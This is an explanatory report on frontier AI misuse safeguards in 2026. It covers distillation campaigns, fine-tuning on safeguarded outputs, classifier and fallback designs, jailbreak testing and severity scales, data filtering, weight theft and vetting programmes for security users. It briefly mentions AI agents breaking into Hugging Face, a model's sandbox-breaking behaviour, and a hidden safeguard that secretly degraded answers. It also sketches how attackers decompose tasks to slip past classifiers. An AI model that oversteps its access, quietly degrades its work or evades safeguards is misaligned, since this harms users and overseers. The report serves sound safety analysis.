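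The new defences seem to help. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that they cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes the result as a 10- to 100-fold fall in the reasoning tokens extracted. If a campaign the size of Alibaba's shrank by that much, it would still yield 1.5 to 15 million exchanges. Anthropic also can only measure a fall in the distillation it can recognise.

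### How much the copies gained

As Toner told the senators, the public evidence doesn't show how much Chinese models gained from distillation. The three American agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement", which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is weak evidence of how much the models improved, as is the amount the companies invest, which CNAS cites.

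The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, months before GPT-5 came out. The list may include data for later versions of V3, but it is weak evidence about R1. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, Fable's safeguards did not keep every distiller out. This is compatible with Zhipu's failure, since Moonshot wanted skills such as software engineering and mathematics, which Anthropic sells to everyone.

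The White House took a more moderate view of the results. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that distillers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models but can produce similar models to sell at lower prices, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

Some researchers think the effect is smaller still. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and that ending it would not hold the companies back much. It does grant that answers from the best models are an efficient way to start teaching a new model to reason, especially when added early in training. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects that ending distillation would cause a temporary setback and hurt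 independent companies most, since the big technology firms have plenty of their own data.

Tracing a gain to a particular model is also becoming harder. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train open models, describes today's distillation as a form of training on synthetic data. In *How distillation is used today*, he observes that open-weight models are now good enough to supply that data, and may be easier to distil because developers can modify them. A Chinese model that improves after distillation may therefore have learned from another Chinese model.

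Anthropic found in its own tests that distillation can significantly improve a model's coding, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The companies therefore plausibly gained a good deal, though they may have used their data less well than Anthropic's researchers did. Anthropic also found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. If this is right, blocking every dangerous answer does not stop dangerous abilities from spreading.

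### Help from harmless answers

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in one hazardous area of chemistry by training an open-weight model on answers from a safeguarded frontier model. None of the answers was dangerous on its own, so the safeguards had no reason to block them. The training made the open-weight model considerably better at hazardous tasks that the frontier model would have refused.

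They measured the improvement as the share of a gap that the training closed. If *W* is the open-weight model's score before training, *F* its score afterwards and *S* the score of a frontier model without restrictions, the share is

(*F* − *W*) / (*S* − *W*).

The training closed about 40% of the gap between the open-weight model and the unrestricted model. For example, if the open-weight model started at a score of 2 and the unrestricted model scored 7, the training would raise the open-weight model to 4. The gain was larger when the frontier model was more capable and when there were more answers to train on. Training directly on harmful answers still worked better, so the safeguards reduced the adversary's gain but did not prevent it.

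The scores come from another AI model, which compared written instructions that nobody tried in a laboratory. In a check on four of the eight tasks, this grader agreed with human experts about which of two responses was better 88% of the time, against 75% for an older method that counted technical keywords. But when the researchers planted mistakes in good responses, the grader lowered the score for only about half of the mistakes, and one wrong step can ruin a chemical procedure. The 40% is reasonable evidence of a real improvement, but it doesn't mean that the model gives a would-be poisoner 40% of the help an expert could.

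The main comparison also used models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Today's frontier models should be better teachers if the trend that Kaunismaa and colleagues found continues. But today's open-weight models also start from a higher level, so closing 40% of the gap might add less than it did then. The experiment provides no direct evidence about hacking or biology, although Anthropic's finding supports the same conclusion.

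In this experiment the classifier made no mistake that its developer could fix. Developers usually test a safeguard by counting how many harmful requests get through and how many innocent ones it blocks, but a safeguard with perfect scores on both measures would still leave this route open. Kaunismaa and colleagues call this an "ecosystem"-level risk because it comes from an adversary having access to two models at once. A better test would measure how capable a model the adversary could build with everything the safeguards let through, and compare that with what the adversary could build without the account. This test would cost more than counting bad answers, and the developer would have to repeat it whenever a stronger open-weight model appeared.

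Refusing every harmless question that might help an adversary would close this route, but it would also deny honest customers help with an ordinary part of science. The alternative is to look at who is asking and what they have asked before. Even this works only until the training is finished, because the adversary then no longer needs an account.

### Skill, traffic and visibility compared

| | Direct use in an attack | Distillation by a rival developer | Training on harmless answers |
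|---|---|---|---|
| Skill the adversary needs | Falling: undergraduates and lone criminals have managed it, though organising the model's work still takes some ability | High: a team that can train a competitive model, with the chips to do it | Moderate: enough to fine-tune an existing open-weight model |
| Traffic | From a few useful answers to thousands of requests | From hundreds of thousands of exchanges to more than 150 million | Thousands of answers in the experiment |
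| What the provider can see | Requests that may look legitimate one by one, and an attack if it connects them | Repetition across many accounts, if it can link them | Ordinary questions in modest numbers |

Distillation by a rival developer produces the most traffic, so providers have the best chance of noticing it. Stopping it partway can still help, because a rival that gets only half the data it wanted may end up with a worse model. An attacker may need only one good answer, so the provider has to recognise the danger from much less activity. In the 2025 operation, Anthropic noticed only after the group had broken into some of its targets.

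Training on harmless answers is the hardest method to detect. A few thousand ordinary questions would hardly stand out in a provider's traffic, and an adversary could buy recorded answers from a reseller without sending any questions. No provider has reported catching anyone doing this, but the lack of reports doesn't show whether it is happening.

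## A public version with the dangerous capabilities blocked

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking to sell openly, and gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. On 9 June it began selling a model of the same class to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Anthropic did so because it believed its new safeguards were good enough.

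Anthropic released the model under two names. Anyone can buy access to Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards block help with hacking and, at launch, blocked most questions about biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted, and only vetted organisations can use it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights, so the restrictions are in the software around the model, and Anthropic can tighten or loosen them without retraining it.

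### What happens to a request

Suppose a customer asks Fable 5 to write an exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw in a program to take control of it. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. When the probe flags a conversation, a larger classifier examines it. This classifier is a language model that Anthropic trained on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks by its own automated testers. The system uses both results to determine whether to block the conversation.

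If the request passes, Fable answers it. If it doesn't, Anthropic's apps switch to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user about the switch. Software that uses the API gets a refusal by default, with a code for the reason, but its developer can choose to have a fallback model answer instead.

Similar classifiers cover biology, chemistry and distillation attempts. At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that Fable performed about as well as Mythos in those sessions.

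A fourth safeguard covers work on building frontier AI models, and Anthropic first designed it to operate without telling the user. According to the original description, quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), it made Fable less effective at such work, for instance by altering the prompt. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. By 11 June, Anthropic had replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus, which is fairer to honest customers but also shows an adversary which requests to rephrase.

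Anthropic also announced that it would keep all traffic to Fable and Mythos for 30 days, including traffic that reaches the models through another company's cloud. It promised to log every time a person looked at this data and not to train on it. The classifiers have to act during a conversation, but the stored data lets Anthropic look for attacks spread over many requests.

Anthropic has since relaxed the rule in response to feedback from business customers. *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, a system it developed with more than 100 of them, keeps the data in the customer's cloud storage, where automated monitoring can still check it. By default, the customer does any human review. Anthropic's September 2026 update announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, let eligible customers use Fable with no retention at all until the new system was ready. In November, some vetted security customers could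 do the same with Mythos 5.2, the version with fewer blocks, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. These customers are probably among the least likely to plan an attack, but criminals have already used a legitimate customer's stolen API key for weeks. Without stored data, Anthropic would find it harder to reconstruct what such a thief had done.

### What the block withholds

A blocked customer still gets whatever help Opus 4.8 will give, so the block withholds only the difference between the two models. Anthropic measured that difference by testing Mythos 5 with its safeguards off.

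| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description of it (1,507 tasks) | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Crash fully patched open-source software through a memory error | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Gain some control over what that software writes to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Progress through the stages of attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine (41 flaws) | 78% | 40% |
| Build a complete working exploit for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine (250 attempts) | 88.4% | 8.8% |

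Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws, but far worse at turning flaws into working attacks. The Firefox test is easier than a real attack because it leaves out the browser's sandbox, which normally contains the damage. Even so, the gap between the models is large enough to make the block worthwhile. The gap also helps explain why Anthropic later allowed Fable to look for flaws but continued to block exploits.

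The classifiers caught nearly all of this work when nobody tried to hide it. On the Chrome test they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns (a turn is one step of the model's work with its tools), so Fable could do some preparatory work before the block. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5, starting from a foothold inside a simulated company network with weak security and no defenders, took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts.

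### The safety margin

Requests about hacking range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with many ambiguous ones in between. If classifiers made no mistakes, a developer could block only the ambiguous and harmful requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that, because classifiers do make mistakes, the company deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless too. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the harm from weak jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier reaches answers that Anthropic blocked only as a precaution.

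Blocking harmful requests also blocks many innocent ones, because so few customers are planning an attack. In a hypothetical example, a developer receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful and 999,900 are innocent. The classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the innocent ones, so it blocks 99 harmful requests and 9,999 innocent ones. About 99% of the blocked requests are innocent, even though the classifier judges 99% of each kind correctly.

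In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *s* the share of harmful requests the classifier catches and *f* the share of innocent requests it wrongly blocks, then the harmful share of all blocked requests is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When very few requests are harmful, most blocks will be mistakes unless the classifier blocks a very small share of innocent requests. If the developer cuts wrongful blocks by 85% and still catches 99% of harmful requests, about 1,500 innocent requests are still blocked, and they make up 94% of all blocks. For half of the blocks to be correct, the classifier could wrongly block only about 1 in 10,000 innocent requests.

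The same calculation shows how many more innocent requests a wider margin blocks. Suppose a narrower setting catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of innocent ones. Switching to the wider setting stops 9 more harmful requests and about 9,000 more innocent ones, or about 1,000 innocent requests for each additional harmful one. That tradeoff may be acceptable if the harmful request could lead to an epidemic, and unacceptable if it would help someone deface a website. A single block is also very weak evidence against a customer, so closing accounts over one would mostly punish innocent people.

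The harm from a wrongful block depends on what the customer gets instead. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that the alternative to Fable was Opus, not Mythos, because Anthropic would not have released the model to the public without the classifiers. Everyone would then have had Opus all of the time instead of 5% of the time. This is a good answer for someone writing an ordinary program in one of Anthropic's apps. It is less comforting to a developer whose software depends on the API and stops when a request fails, or to someone who needs help with a security emergency. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, recounts that when Hugging Face was responding to the break-in by OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's models refused to help, and it turned to an open-weight Chinese model.

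### How serious is a jailbreak?

Anthropic divides jailbreaks into three kinds. A minor jailbreak gets answers from the safety margin, or sometimes from the ambiguous band. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks only a specific dangerous behaviour. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker doesn't need to find a new method for each task.

The difference mattered within days of the launch, when Amazon researchers reported that they had got Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The report led to the US export controls that took both models offline until 1 July. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was defending its own product, but others can check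 its argument by running the same tests on the same models.

To settle such disputes in future, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other available tools, including weaker models, can already do.
- **Breadth** is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
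- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack. A technique that works on the first try scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
- **Discoverability** is how easily someone else could obtain the technique. It is highest when the method is already online.

The Amazon jailbreak would score low on capability gain because weaker models could do the same things. A jailbreak of a model months ahead of its rivals would score high on this criterion, but the score would fall as they caught up. A technique that takes specialist knowledge, skilled prompting and many retries scores low on the last two criteria, but a state intelligence service has specialists and can keep retrying. The scale is therefore better suited to judging how fast misuse will spread among ordinary criminals than how useful a jailbreak is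 to a state.

### How well the safeguards held

Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but didn't expect them to be unbreakable. It planned to repair them quickly if anyone published a universal jailbreak.

The best-known test of the safeguards is a bug bounty, which rewards people for breaking them. Anthropic's launch announcement reported over 1,000 hours of attempts without a universal jailbreak, but nearly all of those hours were spent in a public competition to attack Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. Two of the roughly 100,000 attempts in that competition worked, each on a single, simpler task. A private competition on Fable itself received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. Participants could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, which real attackers might do.

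In an automated test that allowed rewinding, Anthropic had a version of Opus 4.7 without refusals direct the target model through short hacking tasks, with up to 400 turns to split the work into innocent-looking pieces. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7, both with their usual safeguards. Some of the tasks were very simple, so the 5% may not represent much danger. The 57% is more concerning, because Opus 4.8 answers when Fable's classifiers block a request. Its own safeguards fail fairly often, so any protection the design offers against a patient attacker comes from Opus 4.8 being less capable.

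Human specialists did better than the bounty hunters. Within a few hours, testers at the AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got Fable to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to finish a long one. They were still working on this when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned that the time this took is not a fair measure of the safeguards' strength, because its testers also had to adapt their methods to a new kind of task. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, got Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards to exploit a flaw in Firefox. The company already had a method that worked on an earlier version, and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version.

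At the end of June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak. For Fable 5.1, it reported finding no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. That is a somewhat different claim, because a broad technique that takes great skill might not be rated critical.

These tests suggest that getting past the safeguards takes days of expert work, which should keep out amateurs and most criminals. A state that badly wants an exploit can assign experts for a few days, and one narrow jailbreak may be enough to get it. Running a long campaign through Fable would be harder, because the state would need either a universal jailbreak or a steady supply of narrow ones, and Anthropic might notice them.

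### Loosening the blocks

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because its tests had raised concerns beyond the familiar weapons. In one exercise, six pairs, each made up of a biologist and an expert in using AI, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist beat all three pairs that had one. Expert graders estimated that such plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days to write without AI. With only six pairs, this is weak statistical evidence, but it suggests the model can sometimes substitute for specialist expertise, whose scarcity has been one of the main obstacles to making new biological weapons.

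Innocent and dangerous biology are also hard to tell apart. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the public release by weeks or months.

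On 7 August Anthropic introduced the new classifier. It had rewritten the rules for what the classifier allows, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier on them. Fallbacks to a weaker model on biology questions fell by about 85%. Fable could now explain a patient's test results or help a student, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic said the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no figure for how often it missed such requests.

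Anthropic loosened the hacking safeguards in September with Fable 5.1. Users of Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of this drop came from a policy change that allowed Fable to search for software flaws. It still could not write exploits, test a network by attacking it, or look for flaws in programs without their source code. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, so classifiers can become more precise and still be set to block some harmless work.

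Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, again as the public version of a model that vetted organisations can use as Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. The reductions of 85%, 60% and 55% measure different things, so multiplying them together would be a mistake. All three are good for customers, but none measures how many harmful requests now get through.

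Benchmarks give some idea of how much the remaining blocks reduce performance on ordinary work. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a set of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. For most customers, then, the public version is nearly as good as the restricted one.

The models behind the block have meanwhile become better at hacking. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a hacking benchmark, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5, which belongs to the cheaper family that supplies the fallback models, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. So by November, an ordinary Anthropic model could do better on this test than the restricted model of two months earlier. The fallback limits misuse only while the fallback model is much weaker or has strong safeguards of its own, and Anthropic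 will have to rely more on those safeguards as its Opus models improve.

### OpenAI's public release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI took the same approach in September with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for hacking. It sold the model to the public with the most advanced hacking abilities restricted, and gave a small group of testers full use of them.

When Astra's safeguards flag something, the user's task may slow down, pause or stop, but it is not passed to a weaker model. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the user may have to review the flagged action, while a task run through the API stops (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). OpenAI warned that these interruptions could affect long tasks unrelated to security.

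The safeguards interrupt such tasks partly to stop the model from taking actions that nobody authorised. Asking the user to review an action is a sensible check on a model that oversteps its instructions, but it would do little to stop a user who wants the attack to go ahead. Against malicious customers, OpenAI therefore depends on refusals and on stopping the task outright.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forlini. Astra still complied with about one request in twelve. This result is not comparable with Anthropic's 5%, because the companies used different tasks and Anthropic's test included an automated attacker trying to get around the safeguards.

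The companies' ratings are also hard to compare, and an outsider can learn very little from a rating alone about what the public can get from a model. Anthropic put Mythos 5 in the lower of its two risk tiers for hacking because it judged that the model could not yet run a complete operation by itself with new methods of attack. OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating, yet both companies released a limited version to the public and kept the full hacking abilities for selected users.

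### Removing the ability from the model

A developer could instead try to keep a model from ever learning the dangerous skill, most directly by filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on dual-use biology from the data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. They then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this well, whereas methods that suppress knowledge after training had usually failed within a few dozen steps.

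The filtering did not measurably reduce unrelated abilities. It does remove knowledge that vaccine researchers and doctors might want, so even vetted users could not get it from the model. To serve them, a developer would have to train a second model or add the missing material later. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool, and a state with its own biologists and libraries could supply a good deal of it.

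Anthropic researchers got a more modest result in 2025 when they filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's accuracy on harmful questions, measured above random guessing, fell by a third, with no significant loss on other subjects.

Both experiments used models far less capable than Mythos, and both mainly tested knowledge. Filtering may be less effective against skills that come from general reasoning. Anthropic asked its models to predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus would still assemble their outer shells. Its Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models by reasoning alone, without specific training for the task. Hacking skills are probably even harder to remove. Someone who understands a program well enough to find and repair its worst bugs already knows much of what an attacker needs. A model without that understanding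 would be a poor programmer, and programming ability is one of the main things the developer sells.

For now, filtering looks most promising for narrow areas of knowledge that few customers need, such as how to make particular pathogens more dangerous. Blocking at the interface can cover almost anything, and if the developer blocks too much or too little, it can correct that within weeks, as Anthropic did with biology.

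### If someone steals the weights

A thief who copied Fable's weights would have Mythos, because the probe, the classifiers, the fallback and the 30-day store all run on Anthropic's side. The only safeguard left would be the refusals Anthropic trained into the model, which fine-tuning can usually remove.

Anthropic's system card concludes that a determined and well-resourced state would have "a significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic had no evidence that states were making this a priority, and did not think the risk was higher than for other models on the market. It kept its existing ASL-3 security and was still developing protections against such attacks.

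Filtering dangerous material out of the training data would make a stolen model less useful to the thief. Blocking capabilities at the interface doesn't make the weights any less useful to steal, so the public version needs weight security as strong as Mythos's.

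## Access for vetted users

Blocking a model's hacking abilities keeps them from attackers, but also from the people who test and repair software for a living. A developer can check who these people are and what they want to do, then lift some of the blocks for them. By autumn 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all doing this for cybersecurity, and Anthropic had a similar scheme for biologists.

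Vetting gives the developer information about the customer that a classifier lacks, so the developer can answer an ambiguous request from a hospital's security team and refuse the same request from an unknown user. But the developer then depends on its checks being accurate and on every approved customer keeping its account secure.

### How a vetting programme works

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. Customers in the two higher tiers can use the model to attack systems they have permission to test.

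| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming and ranking flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
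| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though demand was causing delays | None |

Individual applicants show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also supply a legal name, address and registration number, and all applicants describe their security work. Anthropic asks for more before it lets anyone write exploits. A small testing firm, for example, needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and proof of recent work such as a redacted report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

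Applicants must also protect their accounts. For the lowest tier, Anthropic requires a second proof of identity at sign-in and a new API key at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will also require a sign-in method that resists phishing, meaning it won't work on a fake website, and will no longer allow long-lived API keys. Red teams (people who carry out authorised test attacks) also need background checks, devices their organisation controls, and limits on outgoing network traffic. Organisations "attest" that they have these controls, so Anthropic mostly relies on their word.

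Approval covers work on the organisation's own code and systems. Work for clients needs a separate application for each service. On Anthropic's business plans, an administrator gives access to particular people once the organisation is approved. An API customer that exceeds the limit on users loses the special access in every workspace until the number of users is back within the limit.

Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with "stated malicious intent". Because attackers can hide their intent, Anthropic also keeps records of most members' use, and people review the conversations that its automated systems flag. It can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Members may still find some legitimate work blocked, and the blocks on biology stay in place.

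### From Project Glasswing to open applications

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which initially gave 12 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations it had chosen access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. The partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic promised $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, according to Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

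Anthropic's tests help explain its caution. Its earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model did so 181 times.

Anthropic's researchers had already used the model to find a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The bug let anyone crash an OpenBSD server by sending it a couple of pieces of data. Outsiders can check both the discovery and the fix in this case. Willison traced the fix to a patch of 25 March, about two weeks before the launch, and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old.

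The partners' results are harder to check. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, roughly 180 a day since the launch. It doesn't say how many they had repaired, and some security experts argue that many of the flaws AI tools find are neither new nor easy to exploit. Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Many partners were also using Mythos to write patches, but somebody still had to check the patches and get users to install them.

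Volunteers who maintain open-source software felt this pressure before Glasswing. Willison quotes Daniel Stenberg, who runs the widely used data-transfer tool curl, as saying he was spending hours a day on a flood of security reports, many of them very good.

In the June announcement, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including companies that run power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200 and noted that Anthropic would not name the new organisations.

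Two hundred is far fewer than the "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic estimates would probably need the best hacking tools to defend themselves. A company can't choose that many one at a time. Anthropic has since tried to reach them by accepting applications and by giving people the model's results without access to the model.

Anthropic set out the second approach in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026). It argued that the risk is greatest when a user can talk to the model directly and steer it. Business customers can therefore have Mythos scan their code through a product called Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos into their products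 on similar terms.

This is a sensible way to serve a hospital or a small firm that only wants its software repaired. It is less safe for open-source programs, because an attacker can copy one into their own repository and get suggested repairs for it. A suggested repair shows where the flaw is, and an ordinary model may then be able to exploit it.

Applications for the three tiers opened in October. Members of Glasswing moved into the Specialized tier without new approval for the models they already used. By November, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.2 to vetted security teams through this programme and to vetted biologists through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

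### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI aimed for a larger group from the start. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and in April added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model with fewer restrictions on security work. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. A week after Anthropic picked its partners, Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Even so, OpenAI at first gave the new model only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

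In May it described three levels of access in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), with examples of how each handled a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites:

- **Ordinary GPT-5.5** refused to write an exploit and offered safer help, such as a tool to check whether a system had the flaw.
- **GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access** wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but would not attack a live website.
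- **GPT-5.5-Cyber** prepared an attack on a live target as well, and successfully tried it on the practice server.

OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, because it had trained the model mainly to refuse less. Anthropic instead uses a single model and sets the limits in the software around it. OpenAI's method makes the weights of its special versions a more convenient target, since a thief would have fewer refusals to remove.

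The programme is now part of a set of security products called Daybreak, and has two tiers. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, gives approved users fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol for work like analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red gives organisations that carry out authorised attacks fewer refusals on the stronger GPT-6 Astra. The most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval, and API requests to it must come from internet addresses on an approved list. OpenAI warns that a contract or purchase does not guarantee any of this access.

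After a company is approved, an owner of its API account must turn Daybreak on for a specific project other than the default one. Users must also enable it for individual requests. This keeps the special access out of software that serves the company's own customers, which matters because OpenAI forbids members to resell the access or share it with outsiders.

Individuals face stricter sign-in rules. Since 1 October 2026 they have needed a physical security key, a small device that holds a secret nobody can copy off it. OpenAI checks the key's model at registration and does not accept passkeys stored on a phone or in a password manager. Members who turn off the extra security or no longer have a qualifying key registered can lose their approval, and must then prove their identity again. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions.

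These checks protect an account after OpenAI has approved it, but they don't help if the approval was a mistake. OpenAI removed some individual Blue accounts after correcting a technical issue in its verification process, and invited their owners to reapply. Some people may therefore have had access without a complete check.

### A chosen list or published criteria

A developer that gives access to a short list of organisations can examine each one closely, start with the software that most people depend on, and watch fewer accounts. If it publishes criteria for access instead, it can reach many more defenders, including ones it has never heard of, but dishonest applicants also learn what evidence they need to produce.

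Anthropic's and OpenAI's access policies differed widely in April, but most of the difference had gone by the autumn. Both companies now let individuals apply for access for defensive work, reserve offensive work for organisations, and review the most sensitive access separately. Anthropic is now more permissive in one respect, since it lifts some of Mythos's blocks for approved individuals, while OpenAI keeps the standard restrictions on Astra for those with individual Blue access.

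Both companies seem to have concluded that a single yes-or-no decision about each customer was too crude. Most defenders don't need to write exploits, so the developer can check them quickly and give them less access. It can then spend its time vetting the few hundred or few thousand who do.

### Google's thirteen days with Argon

Google used vetting to give some users access to a model before the public. In July it had limited an earlier model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners to give defenders "a head start" (Google DeepMind, 2026). On 2 September it opened the Fairwind Program, with more than 650 participating organisations, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026).

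The terms of Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* resemble those of the other two companies. Under these terms, Google runs background checks on organisations, and members may give access only to their internal security teams. Members must use phishing-resistant sign-in, track which employees use the model, and never share or sell it.

On 30 September Google released Gemini 4 Argon, then its strongest model, to members of Fairwind. They and Google's teams got a version without the safeguards against hacking. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities "requires a phased approach" (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). Google was still adjusting its safeguards using feedback from early testers and was taking part in the US government's voluntary scheme for access to models before release.

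Google gave one example of what early access to Gemini 4 Argon had achieved. The security company Wiz used the model to find a critical flaw that earlier models had missed in healthcare software used by hospitals around the world. The flaw exposed sensitive personal information. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) notes that Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had repaired it.

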